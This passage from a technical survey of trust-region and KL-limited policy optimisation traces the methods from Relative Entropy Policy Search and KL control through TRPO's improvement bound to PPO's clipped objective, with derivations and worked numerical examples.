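Kakade had also shown that the natural gradient equals the weights of a particular linear fit to the action values, so a regression can replace the inversion of $F$. Peters and Schaal, in *Applying the episodic natural actor-critic architecture to motor primitive learning*, used such a regression to teach a human-like robot arm to hit a baseball. The policies were motor primitives, which are adjustable movement templates such as splines. In the episodic version, the regression needs only the total return of each attempt, not a value for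 every state. They reported that this version outperformed earlier algorithms by at least a factor of ten.

### Relative Entropy Policy Search

The natural gradient still requires the user to choose a step size, and its approximation fails if the step is large. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) made the limit on KL divergence (also called relative entropy) a constraint of the optimization problem and solved for the new policy. They worried that a policy chosen purely for its observed returns would avoid states where the robot happened to try only bad actions.

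Let $q(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the robot was in state $s$ and took action $a$, and let $p(s,a)$ be the corresponding share under the new policy. The method maximises the average reward per step,

$$\max_p \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

subject to three constraints:

$$\sum_{s,a} p(s,a) \ln \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{a'} p(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a) \;\text{ for all } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} p(s,a) = 1.$$

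The first constraint limits the KL divergence from the data, measured over states as well as actions. This divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything absent from the data. The second constraint requires the share of time spent in each state to match what the transition probabilities $P$ produce. Without it, the solution could put the robot in rewarding states that it cannot reach.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each constraint: $\beta$ to the KL limit, $V(s')$ to the condition for each state and $\lambda$ to the sum. Collecting the terms gives

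$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\left[\delta(s,a) - \lambda - \beta \ln \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right] + \beta\varepsilon + \lambda,$$

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - V(s).$$

The derivative with respect to $p(s,a)$ is $\delta - \lambda - \beta \ln(p/q) - \beta$. Setting it to zero and solving for $p$ gives $p = q\, e^{\delta/\beta}$ times a constant, which the third constraint fixes. If the data come from the old policy, dividing by the share of time in each state leaves

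$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\delta(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\, e^{\delta(s,b)/\beta}}.$$

This update reweights the old policy exponentially, as mirror descent does with a KL penalty. The quantity $\delta$ has the form of an advantage, but $V$ comes from the constraints and need not be the old policy's value function.

The remaining unknowns are $V$ and $\beta$, which acts as a temperature: a low value concentrates probability on the best actions and a high value leaves the policy almost unchanged. Substituting the solution into $\mathcal{L}$ gives the dual function

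$$g(\beta, V) = \beta\varepsilon + \beta \ln \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, e^{\delta(s,a)/\beta},$$

which the algorithm minimises over both unknowns. The problem is convex, so standard optimisers can solve it. The derivative of $g$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\varepsilon$ minus the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the data. At the minimum the two are equal, and the temperature is exactly the one that uses up the permitted divergence.

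If only the first word can change in the station example, the expected scores stay at 0.5, 0.8 and 0. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a temperature of about 1.4 and changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.69, 0.24, 0.07). A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a temperature of about 0.41 and changes them to (0.61, 0.36, 0.03). The expected score rises from 0.51 to 0.54 with the smaller limit and to 0.60 with the larger one.

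### The missing improvement theorem

Peters and colleagues proved no counterpart to the 2002 theorem, though it would be easy to prove one for the exact problem. The old policy's distribution satisfies every constraint, with a KL divergence of zero, so the best solution's expected reward cannot be lower than the old policy's. The argument is the same as for an exact proximal step. It works here because the problem uses the new policy's state distribution, whereas the surrogate objective uses the old policy's.

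The practical algorithm solves a different problem. It replaces the unknown transition probabilities with the next states that the robot reached. The exponential then contains a single observed outcome instead of an average, which favours actions that were followed by good luck. For large state spaces, the algorithm also enforces the second constraint only for averages of chosen features. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions are then approximate and depend heavily on the features.

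Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters describe a further problem with continuous actions in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*. The solution specifies probabilities only for the sampled states and actions, so they fit a policy to the samples, weighting each by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The fitted policy may exceed the KL limit. They also replace the single observed next state with a learned average.

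Relative Entropy Policy Search drops conservative policy iteration's restart distribution, exact mixtures and measured stopping test. The user chooses the limit $\varepsilon$, and Peters and colleagues warn that too large a value can destroy the policy. If the executed policy obeyed the limit exactly and rewards lay between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality would guarantee that the average reward fell by no more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, or about 0.22 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

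### Table tennis and the initial policy

In results averaged over 150 runs, the method outperformed both ordinary and natural policy gradients on three small test problems. Peters and colleagues then applied it to a simulated robot that played table tennis. The robot had many motor primitives, including different forehands, backhands and smashes, and a gating network that selected and combined them. The method trained only the gating network. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a failure.

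The results varied considerably with the initial policy. When the initial policy succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, learning could converge quickly and prematurely at about 39 per cent. With a better initial policy, whose success rate the paper does not report, learning reached up to about 59 per cent.

The form of the update helps explain this sensitivity, because reweighting can only redistribute probability among things the robot has tried. If the best stroke for a certain ball has a probability of one in a thousand, about 90 per cent of batches of a hundred attempts will not include it, and those batches provide no evidence for keeping it in the fitted policy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ delays the loss of such options but does not produce examples of them. Kakade and Langford had made this dependence explicit in their coverage term and offered the restart distribution as a remedy.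 The table tennis experiment had to rely on a good initial policy instead.

### A penalty for leaving fixed behaviour

In KL control, the penalty is part of the task and does not shrink as learning proceeds. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, starts from passive dynamics $p_0(s' \mid s)$, the probabilities with which a system moves between states if nobody intervenes. The controller can choose other probabilities $p(s' \mid s)$, at a cost equal to their KL divergence from $p_0$. Each state also has its own cost $c(s)$. The lowest total cost from state $s$ then satisfies

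$$v(s) = \min_p \left\{ c(s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, v(s') \right\}.$$

The solution is another exponential reweighting, $p^*(s' \mid s) \propto p_0(s' \mid s)\, e^{-v(s')}$. Substituting it back and writing $z = e^{-v}$ gives

$$z(s) = e^{-c(s)} \sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\, z(s').$$

This equation is linear, which is unusual in control theory and makes large problems much easier to solve. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) points out that the penalty also automatically forbids any transition that the passive dynamics forbid.

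Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the same idea for whole paths. If $C(\tau)$ is the sum of the state costs along path $\tau$, the best distribution over paths is

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They showed that path integral control, which Kappen had introduced in 2005 for continuous systems with random noise, is a special case. There the KL divergence becomes a familiar penalty on the square of the control force.

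KL control uses formulas similar to those of Relative Entropy Policy Search, but repeated updates give different results. With a temperature of 1, the first update under either approach moves the station model's first-word probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.68, 0.26, 0.06). In KL control, further updates change nothing, because the reference stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If each update instead starts from the latest policy, the probability of "right" reaches 0.85 after ten updates at the same temperature and approaches 1 with more.

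A fixed reference therefore changes which policy is best. Todorov showed this with shortest paths through a grid, using a random walk as the passive dynamics. With a cost of 1 per step, the penalty inflated the calculated path lengths, though they stayed almost proportional to the true ones. When the cost was raised to 50 per step, the penalty had little effect, and the calculated lengths matched the true ones after rounding.

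### Staying where a learned model is valid

Levine and Abbeel, in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (2014), used a KL limit because their algorithm relied on a learned model of the robot's movements. The model is a set of linear approximations, one for each time step, fitted to a few trial runs. Dynamic programming can find a new controller from this model with little computation, but the approximations hold only near those runs, and the new controller can send the robot far from them. Levine and Abbeel explain that, without a limit, large changes quickly lead to unstable, heavily penalized states, and the algorithm doesn't converge.

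Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current controller, typically five to twenty times, and fit the local model to the recorded movements.
2. Calculate the controller with the lowest predicted cost, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the KL divergence between the new and old path distributions.
3. Train a neural network to imitate the controllers, and penalise the controllers for departing from what the network does.

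In the second step, both path distributions use the same fitted model, so the transition probabilities cancel, as they do for Bagnell and Schneider. The limit then becomes an extra term in the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of that term until the divergence is close to $\varepsilon$.

Levine and Abbeel also describe adapting $\varepsilon$ by comparing the predicted improvement with the actual one, which they estimate from the next fitted model. This resembles the ratio test of numerical trust-region methods, but it adjusts the next step and does not undo a bad one. The KL limit applies to the controllers, so the network benefits only as far as it matches them. Guarantees for the network hold only at convergence and with an exact match.

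In simulation, the method learned to insert a peg into a slot, move an octopus arm with 25 degrees of freedom, swim and walk. It needed fewer samples than earlier methods, including Relative Entropy Policy Search, which could bring the peg to the slot but not insert it. On the three-dimensional peg task, it outperformed a standard method that knew the true dynamics, because fitting a model to samples smoothed out the abrupt changes when the peg touched the walls. Levine and Abbeel attribute part of the advantage to stronger assumptions, mainly that a linear model describes the robot reasonably well locally. For walking, they also started from a demonstration.

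### Three purposes of a KL limit

By 2014, researchers were using the same divergence for three purposes, each of which calls for a different reference point.

| Purpose | Distance measured from | What determines the right size |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable step | the latest policy | how fast estimates from old data become inaccurate |
| Fixed prior | behaviour chosen in advance | how much departure from that behaviour should cost |
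| Protection from a learned model's errors | the data used to fit the model | how far from those data the model stays accurate |

Levine and Abbeel refit their dynamics model after every update, so the region in which it is accurate moves with the controller. If a model is fitted only once, that region stays fixed, and limiting the size of each step does not keep the policy inside it. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the policy moves, a hundred steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of only 0.0001, can end at a divergence of about 1 from the starting policy.

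A penalty for leaving a fixed prior restrains the policy's total movement. It can also protect against a model's errors, provided that the prior's behaviour resembles the model's training data and the penalty has enough weight. A weight chosen to favour familiar behaviour may be too small to keep the policy where the model is accurate.

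## 2015–2016: TRPO extends the guarantee to neural networks

Kakade and Langford's theorem covered only mixtures of policies, and the KL limits used in robot learning had no comparable theorem. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) combined the two. They proved an improvement bound for any two stochastic policies, including neural networks, and based a practical algorithm on it, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The algorithm they ran differs from the one their proof covers, and they listed three of the differences.

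### A bound for any two policies

For any old and new policy, the theorem states that

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

$L$ is the surrogate objective from the station example, with later visits discounted. $\alpha$, previously the mixing weight, is now the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. $A_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude of the advantage of any action in any state. Returns here are not multiplied by Kakade and Langford's factor of $1-\gamma$.

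The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing from two distributions together so that the draws agree as often as possible. Suppose the station model takes a tenth of the full step, so that its first-word probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.64, 0.26, 0.1). If a single random number determines both policies' first words, they can write the same word 94 per cent of the time. In the remaining 6 per cent, the old policy writes "left" and the new one writes "right". The probability of disagreement equals the total variation distance, and such a coupling exists for any two distributions. The rest of the proof has three steps:

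1. The old policy's expected advantage is zero in every state, so the new policy's can differ from zero only through disagreements. These have a probability of at most $\alpha$, and each changes the advantage by at most $2A_{\max}$. The new policy's expected advantage is therefore at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ in size.
2. With probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$, the policies have agreed at every step before time $t$ and are in the same state. Otherwise they may be in different states, whose expected advantages differ by at most $4\alpha A_{\max}$.
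3. Adding up the discounted errors gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \cdot 4\alpha A_{\max}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big) = \frac{4\gamma\alpha^2 A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\gamma\alpha^2 A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As in the 2002 analysis, the surrogate correctly accounts for the first departure from the old policy, so an error can arise only if there is a second departure. Schulman and colleagues also give a proof using perturbation theory, with the same constant.

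In the station example, the general bound is only slightly looser than the one for mixtures. For a step that covers a fraction $m$ of the way to the full update, the general bound gives a penalty of about $1.15m^2$, the bound for mixtures gives $m^2$, and the true error is $0.3m^2$. A trainer who relied on the general bound would choose $m \approx 0.035$ instead of 0.04.

### Why the proven algorithm cannot make the policy worse

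Because the square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, the bound also holds with KL divergence in place of $\alpha^2$. Define

$$M(\pi) = L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The true gain from switching to $\pi$ is at least $M(\pi)$. For the old policy, both the gain and $M$ are zero. The maximum of $M$ is therefore at least zero, so the policy that attains it has an expected return no lower than the old policy's. Repeating this at every update gives monotonic improvement.

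This is a minorise-maximise argument. The function $M$ minorises the true gain, meaning that $M$ never exceeds the gain and equals it at the current policy. The algorithm maximises $M$ because it cannot evaluate the gain directly. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method in statistics, works the same way. Any policy with $M(\pi) > 0$ is an improvement, so the optimiser does not have to find the global maximum, which is rarely possible with neural networks.

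Unlike the 2002 analysis, the theorem has no restart distribution or coverage term and doesn't bound how far the policies can end up from the best one, so the sequence of policies can still stall on a plateau.

### What the penalty costs

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient is

$$C = \frac{4 \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600.$$

A KL divergence of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so no predicted gain could justify such a step.

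Rescaling the rewards does not help, because it changes the gain and the penalty by the same factor. By the first step of the proof, the surrogate is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Pinsker's inequality then implies that $M$ can be positive only if the largest KL divergence in any state is below $(1-\gamma)^2/(8\gamma^2)$, or about 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues used a version of Pinsker's inequality that is looser by a factor of two. The sharper version halves the coefficient to 19,800 and raises the threshold to about 0.00005.

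Besides requiring small steps, the proven algorithm was impossible to run on problems of the size that interested Schulman and colleagues. It needs the exact advantage of every action in every state, and it has to find the state in which the policy changes most. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so checking all its states is impossible.

### The practical algorithm

TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence, averaged over states that the old policy visited:

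$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \delta.$$

The fraction is the importance ratio of a single action, and $\hat{Q}$ is an estimated action value. Using action values instead of advantages changes the objective only by a constant. Each update proceeds as follows:

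1. Run the old policy and estimate the action values.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the objective, and approximate the average KL divergence of a parameter change $\Delta$ by $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix.
3. Solve $Fx = g$ approximately by the conjugate gradient method, which gives the natural gradient direction $x$.
4. Set the step to $\Delta = \sqrt{2\delta / x^\top F x}\; x$, the length at which the approximate divergence equals $\delta$.
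5. Compute the actual surrogate and the actual average KL divergence at the new parameters. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds $\delta$, shorten the step and try again.

The conjugate gradient method needs only products of $F$ with vectors, so the computer never has to store $F$. For the largest network in the paper, with 33,500 parameters, $F$ would have more than a billion entries. Ten iterations of the method were enough, and Schulman and colleagues could estimate $F$ from a tenth of the data. The procedure was still cumbersome, and this was one reason for the switch to clipping in 2017.

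The last step is a line search. Schulman and colleagues report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that severely damaged performance. The line search corrects for the approximations in steps 2 to 4, but it reuses the batch that produced the step and never measures the true return. By contrast, numerical trust-region methods evaluate the real function at the new point, and Kakade and Langford at least measured the predicted gain on new episodes.

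In the station example, a step with $m = 0.4$ has an average KL divergence of about 0.08 per word. With a limit of 0.1, the line search would accept this step, because it is within the limit and the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.032, but the expected score would fall by 0.016.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues looked for such failures in TRPO as it learned to control a simulated humanoid. Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose together along the direction of the update. Later, with the usual batches of about 2,000 state-action pairs, moving in that direction often raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward. With far larger batches, the two matched much more closely, which suggests that sampling error caused most of the problem. Schulman and colleagues had used between 50,000 and a million simulation steps per update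 for their robots, so sampling error probably affected their runs less.

### Single path and vine

Schulman and colleagues estimated action values in two ways. The single-path method runs the old policy through whole episodes and estimates each action's value as the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. This works on a physical robot, but the estimates are noisy because each one depends on everything that happened later in the episode.

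The vine method also begins with ordinary episodes, then selects some of the states they reached. It returns the simulator to each selected state, tries several actions there and runs a short episode after each. These branches share the same random numbers, so that chance affects each action equally. In the station example, a vine could return to the prefix "right" and try "left", "right" and "straight", which would show their advantages of +0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. A single path would show only one of these continuations per answer.

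For the same number of action values, the vine gives much less noisy estimates, but it needs many more simulator calls. It also requires resets to chosen states, which are impossible on most physical robots but easy for text. The branches improve the advantage estimates, but they start from states the old policy reached by itself, so they don't provide the coverage Kakade and Langford sought from their restart distribution.

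### Departures from the theory

Schulman and colleagues state three differences between the theorem and the algorithm:

1. The algorithm uses a limit on KL divergence in place of the penalty. The theoretical coefficient makes the steps prohibitively small, and they found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably.
2. It limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum over all states, which is hard to estimate and to optimise.
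3. The theory ignores errors in the estimated advantages. They note that Kakade and Langford had dealt with such errors, and say that the same arguments would apply here.

The first change alone removes the guarantee. The TRPO experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99. This $\delta$ is almost 800 times the largest KL divergence at which $M$ could be positive, so the theorem never guaranteed that a full-sized step would improve the policy.

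The second change lets the policy shift a great deal in rare states. If the old policy spends a thousandth of its time in some state, a KL divergence of 5 there adds only 0.005 to the average. The robot's behaviour in that state could change completely within the limit, and the new policy might visit the state far more often. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the KL divergence between successive policies on the humanoid task and found that TRPO did at least keep the average within its limit, with similar results on state-action pairs held out from training.

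The list omits another departure from the theory, which gives a state reached at time $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state at step 300 should count about a twentieth as much as the first. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed implementations of eight popular algorithms, including TRPO, and found that all of them leave out this weighting. The surrogate that TRPO estimates is therefore not exactly the one in its theorem. Only one of the eight accompanying papers drew attention to the omission. Nota and Thomas proved that, without the weighting, the ordinary policy gradient update need not be the gradient of any function, and they constructed a case in which it leads to the worst possible policy. Their proof does not extend to natural gradient updates or to a surrogate with fixed data, so it does not show that TRPO fails in this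 way.

### Swimming, hopping and Atari

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The policies were neural networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. The hopper and walker also received a bonus for staying upright, so they could earn a moderate score by standing still. The researchers ran each method five times per task, starting from random initial networks.

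Both versions of TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient did well on the swimmer and on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, but it never learned to hop or walk forward. It used the same update direction as single-path TRPO, but with a fixed penalty coefficient, whereas TRPO rescales every step to fit the KL limit. Schulman and colleagues had tried a range of values for that coefficient and kept the best. The result supports controlling the KL divergence of each update, but it does not test the theorem, whose guarantee did not apply to either method. Two methods that do not use gradients, the cross-entropy method and covariance matrix adaptation, did poorly on the larger problems.

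"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test a limit on the maximum KL divergence only on cart-pole, where the policy had six parameters. The policy learned somewhat more slowly under this limit than under a limit on the average KL divergence, but it reached similar results. The paper concluded that the two limits have a similar effect, although a test with six parameters is weak evidence of how a large network might change in rare states.

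On seven Atari games, with screen images as input, the results were mixed. Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning, an earlier method that learns action values, on four games. But on Breakout it scored 10.8 and the vine version scored 34.2, compared with 168 for deep Q-learning. A method that trained a network to imitate a slow planning algorithm beat both versions of TRPO on all seven games. Each TRPO score came from a single training run, and Schulman and colleagues warn that scores varied substantially between runs. They considered it more important that one general method could handle both walking robots and video games.

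According to the published abstract, the theoretical method guarantees improvement, while TRPO only "tends to give monotonic improvement". ICML, which published the paper, gave it an honourable mention for its Test of Time award in 2025.

### An average in place of the maximum

The theorem penalised the largest divergence in any state, as did a similar bound that Pirotta and colleagues had published in 2013. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average over the old policy's states, which a trainer can estimate from samples. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the same result to analyse TRPO and to train robots under safety constraints. In the notation used here, the bound is

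$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\gamma \bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ sums to 1, and $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any state.

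The proof compares the two state distributions directly. The surrogate's error comes from averaging the new policy's expected advantage over $d_{\text{old}}$ instead of $d_{\text{new}}$, so it is at most $\bar{A}_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. Achiam then shows that

$$\sum_s |d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s)| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

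In each state that the old policy visits, the new policy shifts some probability to different actions, and the amount is at most the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions. This shift may lead to different states for the rest of the episode, but discounting limits the effect to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound still contains one maximum over all states, $\bar{A}_{\max}$. Achiam suggests using either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too small, or a reasonable guess, which may let performance fall. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side would again improve monotonically, but Achiam and colleagues note that the penalty is steep for discount factors close to 1, so they too limited the average KL divergence.

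For such a limit, the bound gives a worst-case loss. Staying at the old policy satisfies the limit and has a surrogate of zero, so the best permitted policy has a surrogate of at least zero. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the penalty then gives

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma \bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the first guarantee for an update with TRPO's average limit, though it assumes exact advantages and an exact solution. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar{A}_{\max} = 1$, it permits a loss of 1,400, even though the return cannot exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. If no state's KL divergence exceeded 0.01 and no action's advantage exceeded 1, $\bar{A}_{\max}$ would be at most 0.14, and the permitted loss would still be 198. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 with $\bar{A}_{\max} = 1$, $\delta$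 would have to be about five billionths.

Achiam also addressed the third of TRPO's stated departures. If the estimated advantages in state $s$ are wrong by at most $c(s)$, the bound still holds with an extra penalty of $2c(s)$ times the total variation distance in that state. The error from changing states shrinks with the square of the step, but this penalty and the predicted gain shrink only in proportion to the step. A shorter step therefore cannot restore the guarantee if the advantage estimates are too inaccurate.

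All these bounds depend on discounting. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that both the 2015 and the 2017 bounds become trivial as the discount factor approaches 1, which is the value usually used for language models.

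## 2017–2020: PPO replaces the constraint with clipping

TRPO needs the conjugate gradient method and a line search for every update, and it does not combine well with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO) to keep TRPO's reliability while using only ordinary gradient steps. PPO moves the limit on update size into the objective. Adding it to a basic policy gradient program takes a few lines of code.

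PPO collects a batch of data with the old policy, then passes over the batch several times in small random portions, taking a gradient step on each. After the first step, the policy being updated is no longer the one that generated the data. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain surrogate objective often led to destructively large updates.

### The clipped objective

A sampled action with importance ratio $r$ and estimated advantage $A$ contributes

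$$L^{\text{clip}} = \min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Contribution | Effect of the sample's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1.2 or less | $rA$ | makes the action more likely |
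| positive | above 1.2 | $1.2A$ | none |
| negative | 0.8 or more | $rA$ | makes the action less likely |
| negative | below 0.8 | $0.8A$ | none |

The minimum matters when a ratio has left the band in the wrong direction. If a good action's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the minimum preserves the gradient that pushes it back up. Clipping without the minimum removes that gradient, and it failed on every task when Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*.

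A ratio that has left the band in the favoured direction gets no such correction. In the station example, the old policy opens with "right" with probability 0.2, and the advantage is +0.29. If one large gradient step raises the probability to 0.5, the ratio becomes 2.5 and the contribution is $1.2 \times 0.29 = 0.348$, the same as it would be at a probability of 0.24 or 0.9. The sample no longer pushes the probability up, but clipping doesn't pull it back to 0.24. Other samples can still push it higher. For example, if the batch also contains the bad opening "straight", making that word less likely frees probability for the other two openings, including "right".

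Clipping turns the harmful update from the same example into an improvement, if the optimiser follows the straight line from the old policy to the new one. After a fraction $m = 0.067$ of the full step, the probability of "right" reaches 0.24, and further increases stop raising the clipped objective. The worse second word continues to lower it, so the objective peaks there. The expected score rises by 0.004, three quarters of the best possible gain. This result depends on $\epsilon$, which the user chooses. With $\epsilon$ above 0.8, the objective would peak where the expected score is lower than before the update.

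### A KL penalty with a moving coefficient

The same paper offers an alternative that subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

$$L^{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[rA - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

After each update, the algorithm measures the average KL divergence and compares it with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. The new coefficient applies only to the next update, so an update that went too far is not undone. Unlike the radius rule in numerical optimisation, this rule depends only on the distance between the old and new policies, not on whether the update made the policy worse.

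Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
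| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Some limit was clearly necessary, although the negative score in the first row comes from a single task. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker. The best clipping setting scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty, a smaller gap than the 0.12 between the best and worst clipping settings. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, the adaptive penalty earned higher average rewards than clipping on three of six robot tasks, but only about half as much as clipping on the humanoid.

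The best fixed coefficient in the experiment was 3, and all the fixed coefficients were far below the one from TRPO's theorem. That coefficient was 39,600 in the earlier example, which corresponds to 396 for the per-step average used here.

### What the paper claims

Schulman and colleagues describe their goal as an algorithm that "emulates the monotonic improvement of TRPO", but they offer no improvement theorem. In the introduction they call the clipped objective a lower bound on the policy's performance, but when they derive it they claim only a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. Only the second bound follows from taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms.

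The stronger statement is false in the station example, because inside the band the clipped objective equals the surrogate, which overstates the true gain. The earlier bounds all include a correction for changed states, but clipping does not.

TRPO's theorem would not guarantee improvement even if a policy kept every ratio in every state between 0.8 and 1.2. The total variation distance in each state could still be as high as 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the theorem's penalty at that distance is 396, while the surrogate's predicted gain could not exceed 20.

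### Measuring the trust region

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked whether PPO stays within any trust region. Their paper, *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, is an early version of their study of TRPO's surrogate. They trained TRPO, the standard PPO program and a minimal version called PPO-M, which keeps clipping but drops several refinements found mainly in the code. At intervals during training on the simulated humanoid and other robots, they recorded the largest ratio and the average and largest KL divergence between successive policies.

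Both versions of PPO consistently exceeded the upper limit on the ratio. Standard PPO kept the average KL divergence small, but PPO-M did not, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the refinements, not clipping, kept the divergence small. For TRPO, the largest KL divergence in a sampled state was several orders of magnitude above the limit on the average, which confirms that limiting the average still allows large changes in individual states.

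They attribute the broken ratio limit to how the optimiser works. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each update, so the first gradient step is the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate. The length of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and it can carry the policy far outside the band. They also prove that whenever clipping changes the solution, the clipped problem has infinitely many solutions, most of them outside the band. This is because the clipped objective has a flat stretch, which is why probabilities of 0.24 and 0.9 count the same in the example above.

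The advantage estimates were unreliable too. On a two-legged walker, the value network's predictions were off by about 50 per cent. Very large batches largely removed the mismatch between surrogate and true reward for TRPO, but not for PPO, whose updates often still pointed towards lower true reward.

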